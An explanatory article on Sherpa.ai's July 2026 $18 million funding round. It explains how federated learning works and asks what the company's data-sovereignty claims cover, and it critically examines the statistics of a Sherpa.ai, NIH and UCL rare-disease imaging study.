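# Sherpa.ai's $18 million round and its federated-learning AI

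## How a model is trained without pooling the data

In July 2026 Sherpa.ai, an AI company from Bilbao, Spain, raised $18 million from the US investor Forgepoint Capital and existing shareholders. According to Tech.eu's *Sherpa.ai raises $18M to support data-sovereign AI development* (2026), the money will pay for further work on its software platform and for expansion abroad in regulated sectors. The platform's selling point, in Tech.eu's words, is that organisations can train AI models together "without sharing sensitive information".

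In federated learning, several data holders train one shared model by exchanging information about the model, while each keeps its own raw records. Whether they avoid sharing anything sensitive depends on what they exchange.

A machine-learning model is a formula with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. In a neural network, most of these are weights, which set the strength of the connections between units. Training means giving the model examples with known answers, measuring its error with a loss function, and adjusting the parameters to reduce the loss. The gradient gives the rate at which the loss would change if each parameter moved slightly, which shows which way to adjust that parameter. The computer moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, then recomputes the gradient and repeats, often for many thousands of steps. The examples are needed only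 to compute the gradient, and they don't all have to be on one machine for that.

Models are ordinarily trained on data held on one machine, or at least in one data centre. Hospitals and banks often cannot use this approach, called centralised training. Garcia-Dias, Triay Bagur and colleagues (2026), in *Making Cross-Continental Federated Learning Repeatable with FLIP*, describe a platform they ran between sites in the United Kingdom and Thailand, and observe that pooling is frequently neither lawful nor contractually possible. Patient data is subject to ethics approvals, governance procedures and limits on transfer. Privacy legislation also stops banks from sharing individual records, even when all of them would gain from a joint model, as Rodríguez-Barroso, Stipcich and colleagues (2020) noted in *Federated Learning and Differential Privacy*, a paper from Sherpa.ai and the University of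 Granada. Organisations may also have commercial reasons not to pool data. Avent, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, point out that the participants may be competitors, each worried that a rival will contribute little and receive the same model.

A hospital that cannot pool its data with other hospitals can still train a model on its own patients' data. Single-site training avoids sharing data, but it works badly when the hospital has few relevant cases, as is normal for an uncommon disease. Evaluations of federated learning therefore need to compare it with centralised training, to measure how much accuracy it loses, and with single-site training, to measure how much it gains.

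### One round of training

In horizontal federated learning, the nodes (the participating data holders) have the same kinds of information about different people. Three hospitals might each hold chest X-rays of their own patients, labelled from the same list of diagnoses. A server coordinates the work, and a round goes like this:

1. The server sends the current parameters of the shared model to the nodes.
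2. Each node trains that model on its own records for a while, which changes the parameters.
3. Each node sends back a model update, meaning its new parameters or the difference from the old ones.
4. The server averages what it has received. The average is the new shared model, and the next round starts from it.

Training continues for a fixed number of rounds or until the model performs well enough. When the nodes are phones, the server picks a fresh sample of them each round, because most are switched off, busy or offline. Selection is simpler in federations of organisations, which Avent and colleagues say typically have between 2 and 100 nodes, nearly all of them always available.

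The standard rule for the averaging step is federated averaging, or FedAvg. If node k holds n_k records out of n in total, and returns the value w_k for some parameter, the new shared value is

w = Σ (n_k / n) · w_k

where the sum runs over all the nodes. Suppose three hospitals hold 100, 300 and 600 records, and after local training they return the values 2.0, 3.0 and 4.0 for one parameter. Their shares of the 1,000 records are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, so the server computes

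0.1 × 2.0 + 0.3 × 3.0 + 0.6 × 4.0 = 3.5

A plain average would have given 3.0. The weighting counts every record equally, so the result is closer to the largest hospital's value. The server repeats this calculation for every parameter in the model, and all three hospitals start the next round from the averaged parameters.

Averaging separately trained models gives exactly the same result as training on the pooled data in one special case, when each hospital takes a single gradient step per round using all its records. Suppose the hospitals had all started the round at 5.0 and used a step size of 1. To land on 2.0, 3.0 and 4.0, they must have found gradients of 3, 2 and 1. The weighted average of those gradients is 0.3 + 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.5, which is also the gradient that a central computer would have found on the 1,000 pooled records. That computer would therefore have moved from 5.0 to 3.5,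 the same value as the weighted average of the hospitals' models.

Taking one step per round has the drawback that every step requires an exchange of messages. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) focuses on this problem. The researchers, who worked at Google, were thinking of mobile phones and assumed that a phone could upload at most 1 megabyte a second. Their paper, which appeared at a conference in 2017, introduced the term "federated learning" and FedAvg. Cryptographers had already been studying computation on encrypted data since the early 1980s, and engineers had averaged locally trained models inside data centres, with at most 16 machines. McMahan and colleagues extended the averaging to large numbers of unreliable devices whose data differ in kind and quantity, and they let each device take many steps before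 reporting back.

Doing more training on each node between rounds greatly reduced the number of rounds needed. One experiment used a standard set of handwritten digits, split among 100 simulated nodes with 600 images each, and a tenth of the nodes took part in each round. With the images shuffled evenly, a small image classifier needed 626 rounds to reach 99% accuracy when each node took one training step per round. It needed only 20 when each node made five passes over its images in batches of ten.

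An experiment with two digit classifiers showed why the server must send out a common starting point. Averaging the classifiers gave a bad model when they began from different random parameters. When they began from the same ones and then trained on different images, their average had a clearly lower loss on the full dataset than either classifier alone.

### When the nodes hold different data

The 20-round result came from evenly shuffled images, but real data holders do not shuffle their records with one another. McMahan and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with the images sorted by digit, so that most nodes had examples of only two digits. The setting that had taken 20 rounds now took 229, which was still fewer than the 483 rounds the single-step method took. But another setting, in which each node made five passes and treated all its images as one batch, took 1,000 rounds,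 so the extra local work had slowed training.

*SCAFFOLD* (Karimireddy, Kale and colleagues, 2019) explains the mechanism, which it calls client drift. Each node's training moves toward the parameters that best fit that node's data, and the average of those separate optima is not necessarily the best model for all the nodes' data.

Long stretches of local training reduce the number of messages, but they also let the models diverge. In an example with invented numbers, two hospitals of equal size train a model with one parameter, w. The first hospital's loss is w², which is lowest at 0, and the second's is 3(w − 4)², which is lowest at 4. If each trains until it reaches its own minimum, the server averages 0 and 4 to get 2. But the combined loss is lowest at 3, because the second hospital's loss rises three times as steeply. More rounds do not help, because each hospital returns to its own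 minimum and the average is 2 again. If the hospitals instead took one small step before each average, the model would settle at 3.

Karimireddy and colleagues proved that drift slows FedAvg even if every node takes part in every round and uses all its data at each step. Smaller local steps reduce drift but also slow training. In their remedy, each node keeps a running estimate of how its gradient differs from the average across nodes and corrects every local step by that difference. The nodes then have to send a second set of numbers along with the first. Other methods constrain the local models, add data to make the nodes more alike, or change which nodes take part in a round. The survey *From Euclidean to Graph-Structured Data* (2026) still treats drift as an open problem that calls for all of these methods.

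The effect of differences between the nodes' data depends on how the data differ. A cancer centre sees a higher share of tumours than a district hospital does, and scanners from different makers produce different-looking images of the same disease. *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence* (Nguyen, Bettinelli and colleagues, 2026) reports that such differences in labels or features make the nodes' updates diverge and slow the training, as do very small local datasets. The hardest case in the taxonomy of Avent and colleagues arises when two nodes attach different labels to the same evidence, as two radiology departments with different thresholds for "abnormal" might. No single shared model can then be right at both, so each may need its own version.

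But uneven data does not always slow training. The sorted digits were a deliberately extreme test. McMahan and colleagues also trained a text model on Shakespeare's plays, with one node for each of 1,146 speaking roles. Training took 41 rounds with this natural, uneven division and 192 with an even one. They guessed that a few roles with very many lines made local training unusually productive.

*Comparing decentralized machine learning and AI clinical models* (Diniz, Vasconcelos and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 160 medical articles containing 8,149 head-to-head comparisons of federated models with the two alternatives. According to a summary by Garcia-Dias and colleagues, centralised training came out ahead in 78% of comparisons on measures such as accuracy, which depend on the cutoff between a positive and a negative finding. It was ahead in only 51% on measures of how well a model ranks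 cases from likely to unlikely. Where both kinds of model were good enough for clinical use, the median difference was between 0.7 and 1.5 percentage points.

Decentralised models were, however, more accurate than models trained at a single site in 83% of comparisons. Where the local model had fallen short of clinical usefulness, the median gains ranged from 7.6 to 27 points. A large hospital with plenty of cases has less reason to expect such big gains, because they occurred at sites that did not have enough data of their own.

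### Different information about the same people

So far, the nodes have held the same kinds of information about different people, which is called horizontal federated learning. In vertical federated learning, they hold different kinds of information about the same people. *Federated Machine Learning* (2019) set out the two categories as the method spread from phones to organisations. *Exploring Machine Learning Models for Federated Learning* (2023) gives the vertical example of a local bank and an insurance company with the same clients. The bank knows about their accounts, and the insurer knows about their policies and claims. If all the data were in a single spreadsheet with a row for each person, horizontal nodes would hold different rows and vertical nodes would hold different columns.

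FedAvg does not work here because a parameter that multiplies "months overdrawn" at the bank has no counterpart at the insurer to be averaged with. Instead, the two companies first identify the customers they share. Each then runs its own part of the model on its own columns, and they exchange intermediate results about those customers rather than whole sets of parameters. Often only one party has the labels, which are the answers the model must learn to predict. *Towards the Next Frontier of LLMs, Training on Private Data* (Jimenez-Gutierrez, Zuazua and colleagues, 2026), a Sherpa.ai study, gives the example of a money-laundering investigation in which one institution holds the labels and others hold transaction narratives, customer messages or compliance notes on the same customer.

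The difference persists after training. In the horizontal setting, each node typically receives a complete copy of the model and can use it without further contact with the others. A vertical model stays split among the parties. The Spanish data protection agency, AEPD, stresses that they must cooperate for every prediction, so they have to keep working together for as long as they use the model.

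### What stays and what travels

The Next Web's *Spain's Sherpa.ai raises $18M for AI that never touches your data* says each hospital or bank shares "only the lessons, not the records". This is accurate but incomplete, because the lessons are calculated from the records. On the platform of Garcia-Dias and colleagues, individual patients' rows and images stay in the hospital, but parameter updates, counts of matching patients, performance figures from each round and software logs leave it.

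Federated learning leaves the raw records where they are, but in every round it sends model updates derived from them to someone else. McMahan and colleagues argued in 2016 that these updates can never contain more information than the data behind them, and will generally contain much less. Even so, for some simple models an update can reveal exactly which words a person has typed. In the European Union's *TechDispatch on Federated Learning* (2025), data protection regulators warn against assuming that the exchanged data or the finished model are anonymous. Sherpa.ai's researchers also acknowledge the risk. Rodríguez-Barroso and colleagues wrote in 2020 that keeping data in their silos does not completely assure privacy, and Jimenez-Gutierrez and colleagues wrote in 2026 that it provides no formal guarantee against leaks from model updates.

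## The July 2026 round, the company and its sovereignty claim

Model updates leave the hospital or bank that produced them, so a customer has to trust the company whose software handles them. Part of Sherpa.ai's appeal in Europe is that it is a European supplier, though it took on an American shareholder in July 2026.

### Who put in the money

News of the funding round came out on 6 July 2026. Five investors put in a total of $18 million (almost €16 million). Tech.eu names Forgepoint Capital as the new investor and Mundi Ventures, Ekarpen, Allegra Holdings and SETT as existing shareholders. Forgepoint supplied only part of the money, though some headlines mention no other investor. Tech.eu does not say how much each investor contributed.

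Forgepoint Capital is a Silicon Valley venture capital firm that specialises in cybersecurity and AI. It says it manages more than $1 billion, so the entire Sherpa.ai round would be less than 2% of that. A separate company called Forgepoint, whose AI agent prepares price quotes for manufacturers, raised $9.8 million three months later, as Sunil (2026) reported in *Forgepoint raises $9.8 million seed round to automate manufacturing quotes with AI*.

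The other four investors are Spanish, and *España quiere tener su propia IA "soberana"* (Vallejo, 2026) explains who is behind them. Two of the round's five investors are government investment vehicles. Ekarpen is the Basque Government's venture capital vehicle, and SETT, the Sociedad Española para la Transformación Tecnológica, is the central government's company for investing in technology. Mundi Ventures is investor Javier Santiso's fund, and Allegra Holdings belongs to the Losantos Ucha family, which owns the largest fortune in the region of La Rioja.

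Vallejo also writes that Forgepoint led the round, whereas Tech.eu says only that the round "includes" Forgepoint, and The Next Web that it "joined". The difference matters because a lead investor usually negotiates the price and terms that the others accept, and often takes a board seat. The accounts are compatible, since a firm that led the round also joined it. But Vallejo's account of the deal is not fully reliable, because the same article says the Spanish state invested "through" Forgepoint, which confuses two separate shareholders.

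The accounts conflict on whether SETT was already an investor in Sherpa.ai. Vallejo says that this was the first time the state became a shareholder in the company. Handley (2026) says the same in *Sherpa.ai quiere construir una IA segura desde España*, but credits Vallejo's publication, Xataka, as the source. Tech.eu lists SETT among the existing investors, as does the EIC Scaling Club, an EU-funded programme for growing technology companies. Sherpa.ai is a member of the club and Tech.eu helps to run it, so the club and Tech.eu are not fully independent sources.

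If SETT invested earlier, it can't have been much earlier. The Council of Ministers approved its creation only in July 2024, as the Ministerio para la Transformación Digital y de la Función Pública announced in *The Government launches the ‘Spanish Society for Technological Transformation’ (SETT)* (2024). Vallejo says Sherpa.ai held no funding round between 2021 and 2026. SETT could still have bought shares outside a round, or taken over a stake from another public body, since the ministry gave it the job of grouping the state's holdings in technology projects. Tech.eu's version seems somewhat more likely, because a programme that Sherpa.ai belongs to gives the same account. Neither source gives a date or an amount for the earlier investment.

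Tech.eu, the EIC Scaling Club, Vallejo and Handley also give no valuation, no shareholdings and no revenue for Sherpa.ai. Without a valuation, outsiders cannot work out how much of the company the new money bought. Suppose all €16 million went into new shares, and the company was worth V million euros just before the deal (its pre-money valuation). The investors' combined share for their new money is then

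16 / (V + 16)

For two invented values of V, €48 million and €144 million, that share would be 25% and 10% respectively. Forgepoint's own share must be smaller than the combined share, because four other investors contributed. Spain generally requires government approval before an investor from outside the EU takes 10% or more of a company working on a critical technology, and AI is on the list.

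### From voice assistant to federated learning

Xabi Uribe-Etxebarria, who is still chief executive, founded Sherpa.ai in Erandio, just outside Bilbao. The company's first product was a Spanish-language voice assistant. *Sherpa.ai*, the company's entry in Tech.eu's funding database, dates the founding to 14 years ago and still describes the product as a predictive and conversational assistant for makers of consumer goods. That description fits the company as it was in January 2019, when Tech.eu reported an $8.5 million round for a "Spanish voice assistant startup".

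By 2020 the company was also working on federated learning. In a paper written that year with the University of Granada, Rodríguez-Barroso and colleagues presented an open-source framework, a set of free software tools for building federated systems. It combined federated learning with differential privacy, which adds noise to limit what a result can reveal about any one person. This work was related to voice assistants. An assistant improves by learning from what people say and do on their own devices, and Google had devised federated learning for data of that kind.

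In March 2021 Sherpa.ai raised another $8.5 million to expand in Europe with AI for data privacy, and shifted towards business customers. The 2019 and 2021 rounds are easy to mistake for one because both raised $8.5 million, but the database lists the first as €7.3 million and the second as €7.1 million. The July 2026 round was larger than the two combined.

In September 2022 Sherpa.ai signed an agreement with Telefónica Tech, the digital services arm of the Spanish telecoms group, and that November it announced another with the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency. Around 2024 the Spanish technology and defence group Indra came close to buying the company, according to Vallejo, who draws on the newspaper *El Mundo*. The sale would have left Sherpa.ai under Spanish industrial ownership. The company remained independent and about two years later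 raised money from an American fund, five years after its previous round.

The company also plans to use the new money to win more work from large companies and public institutions. The EIC Scaling Club says Sherpa.ai is developing applications for large language models, the type of AI behind chatbots, and for systems of several AI agents working together.

### The customers

Tech.eu reports that Sherpa.ai signed contracts "in recent months" with Indra, the NIH, the genomics company Centogene, the banks Laboral Kutxa and Unicaja, and the security group Prosegur. Handley and The Next Web attribute the list to Sherpa.ai. Some reports use Laboral Kutxa's older name, Caja Laboral.

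"In recent months" is doubtful for at least one of them. The NIH agreement of November 2022 already concerned the diagnosis and treatment of disease, and Sherpa.ai and the NIH have since published a study of rare-disease diagnosis with University College London. They may have signed a newer contract, but their relationship is several years old. The EIC Scaling Club more carefully describes the agreements as "previously signed".

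The reports give only names and sectors for the other five. They omit the price, length and start date of every contract, and do not distinguish a paid trial in one department from software in daily use. Handley gives fraud detection at banks and fault prediction in factories as examples of what the technology could do, but does not tie either to a named customer.

The list also doesn't show whether these customers are training models together. Federated learning needs at least two data holders. A bank might federate with other banks, or with its own subsidiaries where the law or internal rules keep their data apart. It might equally have bought the platform to train and run models on its own machines, which would be private but hardly federated. A shared fraud model would be an obvious project for the two banks on the list, but none of the reports mentions one.

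El Español's *Sherpa y Kentkart firman un acuerdo para llevar la tarificación inteligente* (2026) describes a further deal made after the round, an alliance with Kentkart, which makes ticketing systems for public transport. Kentkart's platform handles payment by bank card and account-based ticketing, which calculates fares from the journeys recorded on a passenger's account. The partners want to add Sherpa.ai's federated AI to the platform to set fares. Journey records show where people live, work and see a doctor, so transport operators have good reason not to pool them. Operators in different cities would suit horizontal federated learning because their records have much the same form.

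### Next to Multiverse Computing

Another Basque AI company, Multiverse Computing, founded in San Sebastián in 2019, raised €500 million the same month, about 31 times as much as Sherpa.ai. The two companies share investors. In *Why We’re Doubling Down on Multiverse Computing* (2026), Henault, a partner at Forgepoint Capital International, writes that his firm led Multiverse's round jointly with the French bank BNP Paribas and the investment firm Bullhound Capital, and that SETT took part. Indra is a customer of both companies.

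Multiverse sells a different product. According to Invest in Spain's *Forgepoint leads Multiverse Computing €500 million funding round*, its software compresses AI models by up to 95% with little loss of accuracy, so they can run on cheaper hardware or on a phone. Henault gives a pre-money valuation of €1.5 billion, five times the valuation a year earlier, and says annual recurring revenue (the yearly value of current subscriptions) grew more than tenfold over the same period. Henault's firm benefits if others think well of Multiverse, and the article gives growth rates but not the revenue itself. Even so, investors in Multiverse have published far more about their deal than anyone has about Sherpa.ai's.

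The state has also put less money into Sherpa.ai than into other Spanish companies. In June 2026 the Ministerio para la Transformación Digital y de la Función Pública (2026) announced that SETT would invest €107 million in Multiverse, nearly seven times the whole Sherpa.ai round. Six days later the ministry announced €19.1 million for Substrate AI, another Spanish company. SETT's contribution to Sherpa.ai in July must have been smaller than either, since all five investors together put in about €16 million.

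Some Spanish coverage presented the Sherpa.ai investment as a first step towards a sovereign Spanish AI, though €16 million is a small sum for that goal. Handley is more careful, and notes that the state's shareholding does not give Spain a national model comparable to those of the big technology companies.

### What "sovereignty" has to cover

Uribe-Etxebarria says the platform lets companies and governments use AI "without giving up control, privacy and sovereignty over their data". Data sovereignty means an organisation's or a state's control over where its data is stored, who can use it and whose laws govern it. Handley breaks the subject down in a similar way but also includes the infrastructure the models run on. A customer choosing a supplier also has to consider who owns it.

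Control in one of these respects does not ensure control in the others. For example, a Spanish hospital could train a model jointly with the NIH without its records ever leaving Madrid. But the data centre holding them could belong to an American cloud company, and the training software could come from a Spanish vendor with an American shareholder.

Federated learning leaves the raw records where they were, even if that was a foreign company's cloud.

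In federated learning, each node trains on its own machines or on rented ones, but somebody also has to run the server. That can be one of the participants, an outside body they all trust, or the vendor. In an earlier profile, the EIC Scaling Club called Sherpa.ai's product a SaaS (software as a service) platform, which normally means that the vendor runs the software and customers reach it over the internet. The label is loose, and a vendor can offer both an online service and a version that customers install themselves. Still, it gives a customer reason to ask who operates the server under its own contract.

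Handley writes that participants exchange encrypted updates. Whether the server's operator can read them depends on the kind of encryption. Ordinary encryption protects an update in transit but lets the recipient decrypt it, so whoever runs the server can read each hospital's update. Secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that shows the server only the sum of all the updates, would prevent that.

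### A US shareholder and the CLOUD Act

The Next Web calls Forgepoint's investment a "notably American vote" for a company built on Europe's anxieties about foreign control of AI. Legal concerns about such control usually centre on the CLOUD Act, which the US Congress passed in March 2018. Microsoft had refused to give American investigators emails that it stored in Ireland, and the case had reached the Supreme Court. The Act settled the question by requiring a provider under US jurisdiction that receives a valid order to hand over data in its "possession, custody, or control", wherever it is stored, including in Europe. EU data protection law restricts such handovers, so a provider can face conflicting legal obligations.

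Forgepoint's stake does not by itself expose Sherpa.ai's customers to such an order. The Act covers providers of communication services and of remote computing services, which store or process data for the public over a network, and a venture capital fund provides neither. A minority shareholder also ordinarily has no right to the files of the company's customers. It may have votes, a board seat and access to the accounts, but it could not produce a hospital's records if a court ordered it to.

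American investigators would have to direct the order at Sherpa.ai itself, and a US court would need jurisdiction over the company, which depends mainly on its own business in the United States. Its work for the NIH is probably a stronger connection than the nationality of one investor, and that work began before Forgepoint bought any shares. A European customer worried about American courts should arguably look more closely at Sherpa.ai's US contracts, and any office or servers it has there, than at its shareholders.

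Sherpa.ai would also need to have something to hand over. The usual reply to the CLOUD Act worry is that software running on the customer's premises leaves the vendor with no customer data. The reply is sound for that arrangement. How far it holds in others depends on who runs the server and on whose machines:

| Who runs the server | What Sherpa.ai would hold | What a US cloud company would hold |
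|---|---|---|
| A customer, on its own machines | Nothing, unless it has remote access for support | Nothing |
| A customer, on machines rented from a US cloud company | Nothing, with the same exception | The updates and the shared model |
| Sherpa.ai, as an online service | The updates, the shared model and the training logs | The same, if Sherpa.ai rents its machines from one |

The table omits the raw records because they stay with the nodes in all three arrangements. In the last case, a court that obtained everything Sherpa.ai held would get model updates, which may leak information about the training data, but no patient files. With secure aggregation, it would get only sums over many nodes, provided that the system never stored the individual updates in readable form. A node that keeps its records in an American company's cloud is exposed to the CLOUD Act regardless of who owns Sherpa.ai,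 unless it encrypts the data with keys that the cloud company does not have.

Ownership matters more for what may happen to the company later. Venture capital funds make money by selling their shares, often when a larger firm buys the whole company. If an American corporation took over Sherpa.ai, a US court could order the new parent to produce whatever it could obtain from its subsidiary. The parent would also control software updates, which could change what the program sends out, even for customers who run the platform on their own premises. Those customers can guard against this by testing each release and blocking connections they have not approved. Two public shareholders might resist a foreign takeover, but nothing published about the round shows whether they have the votes or a veto.

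The Spanish state's shares raise a similar question for customers outside Spain. A German hospital with doubts about an American fund could reasonably ask what influence a Spanish government company has over Sherpa.ai. Sherpa.ai is based near Bilbao, so Spanish courts can give it orders whoever its shareholders are.

The shared model can cross a border without a court order. When a European hospital trains a model horizontally with the NIH, the NIH gets the model too, which is the purpose of the collaboration and may suit the hospital. But the hospital's control over its patient files does not extend to a model trained partly on them, unless the participants agree by contract on how each may use it.

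## A rare-disease study with the NIH and University College London

In December 2025 researchers from Sherpa.ai, the NIH and University College London (UCL) published a study of federated learning on a group of inherited muscle diseases. *Training Together, Diagnosing Better* (Brull, Aguti et al., 2025) reports that a model trained on microscope images from both the NIH and UCL scored higher than a model trained at either institution alone. The images come from real patients in two countries, so the study is more demanding than one that splits up a public dataset. But the shared model's lead over the one trained at the NIH alone amounts to fewer than two images.

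### The disease and the four classes

Collagen VI is a protein that forms a mesh of fine beaded threads around muscle fibres and helps keep them intact. Cells build it from three chains, each with its own gene (COL6A1, COL6A2 and COL6A3), and a harmful mutation in any of these genes can cause a collagen VI-related dystrophy. The illness ranges from the mild Bethlem muscular dystrophy to the severe Ullrich form. *A Convolutional Neural Network for the Automatic Diagnosis* (Bazaga, Roldán and colleagues, 2019) lists as symptoms muscle weakness, over-flexible joints in the hands and feet, stiffened joints elsewhere, and breathing trouble that can require a ventilator.

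Even specialist centres see few cases. According to Institut de Myologie's *Ten years of diagnosing congenital muscular dystrophies and congenital myopathies*, a team at Great Ormond Street Hospital in London reviewed 1,927 people with suspected muscle disease of this general kind and found 208 with a confirmed congenital muscular dystrophy. The collagen VI genes accounted for 40% of the genetic variants in that group, which suggests roughly 80 patients in a decade.

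To look for the disease, a laboratory grows connective-tissue cells from a skin biopsy, gives them vitamin C for several days so that they deposit collagen, and marks the collagen VI with a fluorescent antibody. Healthy cells show many parallel threads. In the Ullrich patient described in *Characterization of a rare case of Ullrich congenital muscular dystrophy*, the threads were sparse, dotted and broken. The pattern varies widely between patients. In the eight people covered by *Extracellular Matrix Disorganization and Sarcolemmal Alterations in COL6-Related Myopathy Patients*, it ranged from collagen trapped inside the cells to speckled fragments outside them.

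A genetic test has to confirm the diagnosis, and it often turns up a variant whose effect nobody knows. Brull and colleagues therefore wanted a model that could tell from the image what kind of mutation a patient has. Their model chooses among four classes, of which one is a healthy control and the other three are mutation types:

- **Exon skipping.** The cell leaves out one of the gene's coding segments (exons), so the protein chain lacks a piece.
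- **Glycine substitution.** In the coiled part of the chain, every third building block is the amino acid glycine, and the mutation replaces one of them.
- **Pseudoexon insertion.** One particular mutation, deep in a non-coding stretch of COL6A1, makes the cell read 72 extra letters as if they were code.

In all three types, one faulty gene copy is enough to cause disease, because the abnormal chains still join the mesh and disrupt it. Specialists struggle to tell the types apart by eye. Images from patients who inherit two non-working copies show little or no collagen VI, which is easy to spot, and the model has no class for these patients.

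A laboratory could use a correct answer to decide where in the genes to look. For a suspected pseudoexon, it would need to check only one known spot. Brull and colleagues also hope to use the model to interpret unclear variants and measure whether a treatment repairs the collagen. They did not test any of these uses.

### The images, and an earlier model that did not travel

The dataset has 331 images, nine tenths of them from the NIH.

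| Class | NIH images | UCL images |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy control | 84 | 7 |
| Exon skipping | 71 | 11 |
| Glycine substitution | 94 | 5 |
| Pseudoexon insertion | 51 | 8 |
| Total | 300 | 31 |

Two of UCL's 11 exon-skipping images actually come from patients with a short deletion, which the researchers put in the same group.

The images come from 82 people with the disease and eight healthy controls, according to the supplement by Brull and colleagues, although their paper describes all 90 as patients. The images are unevenly spread among these people. One healthy person supplied 39 of the NIH's 84 control images, and three patients with the same mutation supplied 46 of its 94 glycine images. All seven of UCL's control images come from one 54-year-old woman. Pictures of the same person's cells tend to look alike, so the images give the model less variety than the figure of 331 implies.

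The two institutions used several microscopes. Some were confocal, which photograph thin slices that the software then merges, and others were ordinary wide-field instruments. The variety matters because a model can come to rely on how one microscope's images look.

Bazaga and colleagues had trained an earlier model on 276 images from a single Barcelona hospital, all taken with one confocal microscope. Its only task was to separate patients from controls. The software cut each image into 256 patches, classified every patch and took a majority vote. It reached 0.95 on the patches, and the vote classified every whole image in the test set correctly.

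When Brull and colleagues applied this model to the NIH's images, its F1 score (a measure of classification quality, explained below) fell to 0.69 and its accuracy to 74%. Patients account for 216 of the 300 NIH images, so a program that always answered "patient" would have been right 72% of the time. The fall in F1 may be understated, because Brull and colleagues compare the NIH result with 0.95, the Barcelona score for patches, whereas whole images had scored 1.0.

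I find this the study's most persuasive result because it is based on hundreds of images and gives a practical reason to train at more than one site.

 It has nothing to do with federated learning as such, since pooled data would address the same weakness.

Brull and colleagues also trained a new model on NIH images alone. Reduced to the same two classes, it reached an F1 of 0.94 on NIH images held out from training. Its training images came from the same microscopes as the test images, so the score does not establish that its design is better than Barcelona's.

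### The federated model and its scores

The federated model has two parts. The first, EfficientNet-B0, is an image-recognition network that had already learned general visual features from ImageNet, a collection of over 14 million labelled pictures. It turns each microscope image into a list of numbers. The second is a small classifier that learns to use those numbers to assign the image to one of the four classes. This suits a rare disease because only the classifier has to be trained on the few available images. The researchers also added rotated, flipped and brightened copies of the training images.

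The researchers set aside 24 images for testing, 20 from the NIH and four from UCL, which left 280 NIH images and 27 UCL images for training. The server combined the two sites' parameters using FedAvg. If it weighted them by number of training images, as the formulas in the supplement imply, the NIH's parameters had 91% of the weight in every average.

The main measure is the F1 score, which combines two others. Precision is the share of the model's answers for a class that are correct, and recall is the share of the true members of that class that it finds. Suppose a test contains six pseudoexon images, and the model finds five of them but also gives that label to three other images. Its precision is 5/8 and its recall 5/6. F1 is their harmonic mean:

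F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.71

Brull and colleagues calculated this for each of the four classes and took the plain average, so that a common class counts no more than a rare one. They trained each model ten times and reported the mean, with the standard deviation in brackets here:

| Model | F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| NIH images only | 0.747 (0.024) | 0.754 (0.022) |
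| UCL images only | 0.582 (0.037) | 0.567 (0.038) |
| Federated | 0.820 (0.032) | 0.825 (0.031) |

The abstract gives the single-site F1 scores as 0.57 to 0.75, but the lower figure matches UCL's accuracy, not its F1.

### How much 24 images can show

On average, the federated model classified 19.8 of the 24 test images correctly, compared with 18.1 for the NIH model and 13.6 for the UCL model. Brull and colleagues describe the gain over the NIH model, an average of 1.7 images, as a relative improvement of 9.8% in F1.

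The small standard deviations offer less reassurance than they seem to. All ten runs used the same 24 test images, so the spread reflects only the randomness of training. It is good evidence that federated training does better on those particular images, but says little about other patients. For a model with a true accuracy of 82.5%, the luck of which 24 images end up in the test would by itself produce a standard deviation of

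√(0.825 × 0.175 / 24) ≈ 0.078

or more than twice the reported 0.031. An exact 95% confidence interval for 20 correct answers out of 24 runs from about 63% to 95%. For the NIH model's 18 out of 24, it runs from about 53% to 90%.

Both models were tested on the same images, so overlapping intervals don't settle which is better. In *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?*, Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues (2025) give a formula for the probability that the lower-scoring of two models is really at least as good as the other. The result depends on the images that only one model gets right. Across a range of medical tasks, they found that two models were typically both right on about two thirds of the images. Here that would be 16 images, leaving four that only the federated model got right and two that only the NIH model did.

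With those numbers, the formula gives a 23% chance that the NIH model is at least as good. That chance ranges from 12% to 27%, depending on how often the models agree. For the UCL model, which got 14 right, the chance is between about 1% and 5%. So the federated model is very likely better than UCL's own model on this kind of test, but its advantage over the NIH's is unproven. The calculation assumes the 24 images are independent, so the evidence is weaker if several show the same person's cells.

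Brull and colleagues are not alone in this. Christodoulou and colleagues examined papers from a leading medical imaging conference and estimated that the chance of a false claim was above 5% in 86% of the classification papers they could assess. But the median test set in that field had 500 images.

The choice of test images adds some doubt. Experts picked ten of the 24 by unexplained criteria, and the researchers drew the rest at random to balance the classes. The hand-picked images could be unusually clear or difficult, although all three models classified the same ones.

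Brull and colleagues acknowledge that their dataset is small and that two sites offer limited variety. They argue that rare diseases leave little choice, so they used all the data available to them and accepted the differences between the sites. The scarcity of data is a fair explanation for training on 307 images, but a weaker one for testing on 24. In their NIH-only experiment they used ten-fold cross-validation, which divides the data into ten parts and tests on each part in turn after training on the other nine. The same procedure across both sites would have tested the federated approach on all 331 images.

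### Where the training ran

Brull and colleagues describe centralised training as the benchmark for federated learning, and their supplement sets out the mathematics for both, but they report no score for a model trained on the combined images. Readers therefore cannot tell whether federated training reduced accuracy, or by how much.

The researchers note that data protection law typically prohibits pooling, which would explain the lack of a pooled model if the images never left the two institutions. The study is unclear about whether they did. It describes each dataset as staying at its own institution, and a diagram shows one node at the NIH and another at UCL. Yet the methods section states that all experiments ran on "a machine" with a four-core Intel processor and 64 GB of memory. This may describe the computer at each site, or it could mean that the researchers brought both sets of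 images together and simulated the federation, in which case they could have trained a pooled model with little extra effort.

The study does not report the number of training rounds or the amount of local training in each, which would help to settle this question. Readers also cannot check whether the federated model just trained for longer than the single-site ones. The data and code are not public. Sherpa.ai helped to fund the work, and its chief executive is a co-author, so an independent repetition would be valuable.

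Sherpa.ai was more explicit in a study from a month earlier, *Federated Learning for Pediatric Pneumonia Detection* (2025). The researchers divided 5,856 public chest X-rays of children from Guzangzhou among simulated hospitals, deliberately making the data uneven. They trained a model on the pooled data as a baseline and set aside 496 images for testing, about 20 times as many as in the collagen study. Federated training reached 90% accuracy, compared with 61% for single-hospital models. The test is statistically much stronger, but because the hospitals are simulated, it cannot show how the method handles real differences between institutions.

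On its *Healthcare & Life Sciences* page, Sherpa.ai presents the collagen study as proof of better prediction "without transferring sensitive data" and of savings in energy and bandwidth. Brull and colleagues report no measurements of either. They acknowledge that model updates can leak information, and with only two participants, each can subtract its own contribution from the average to recover the other's.

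### What each site gained

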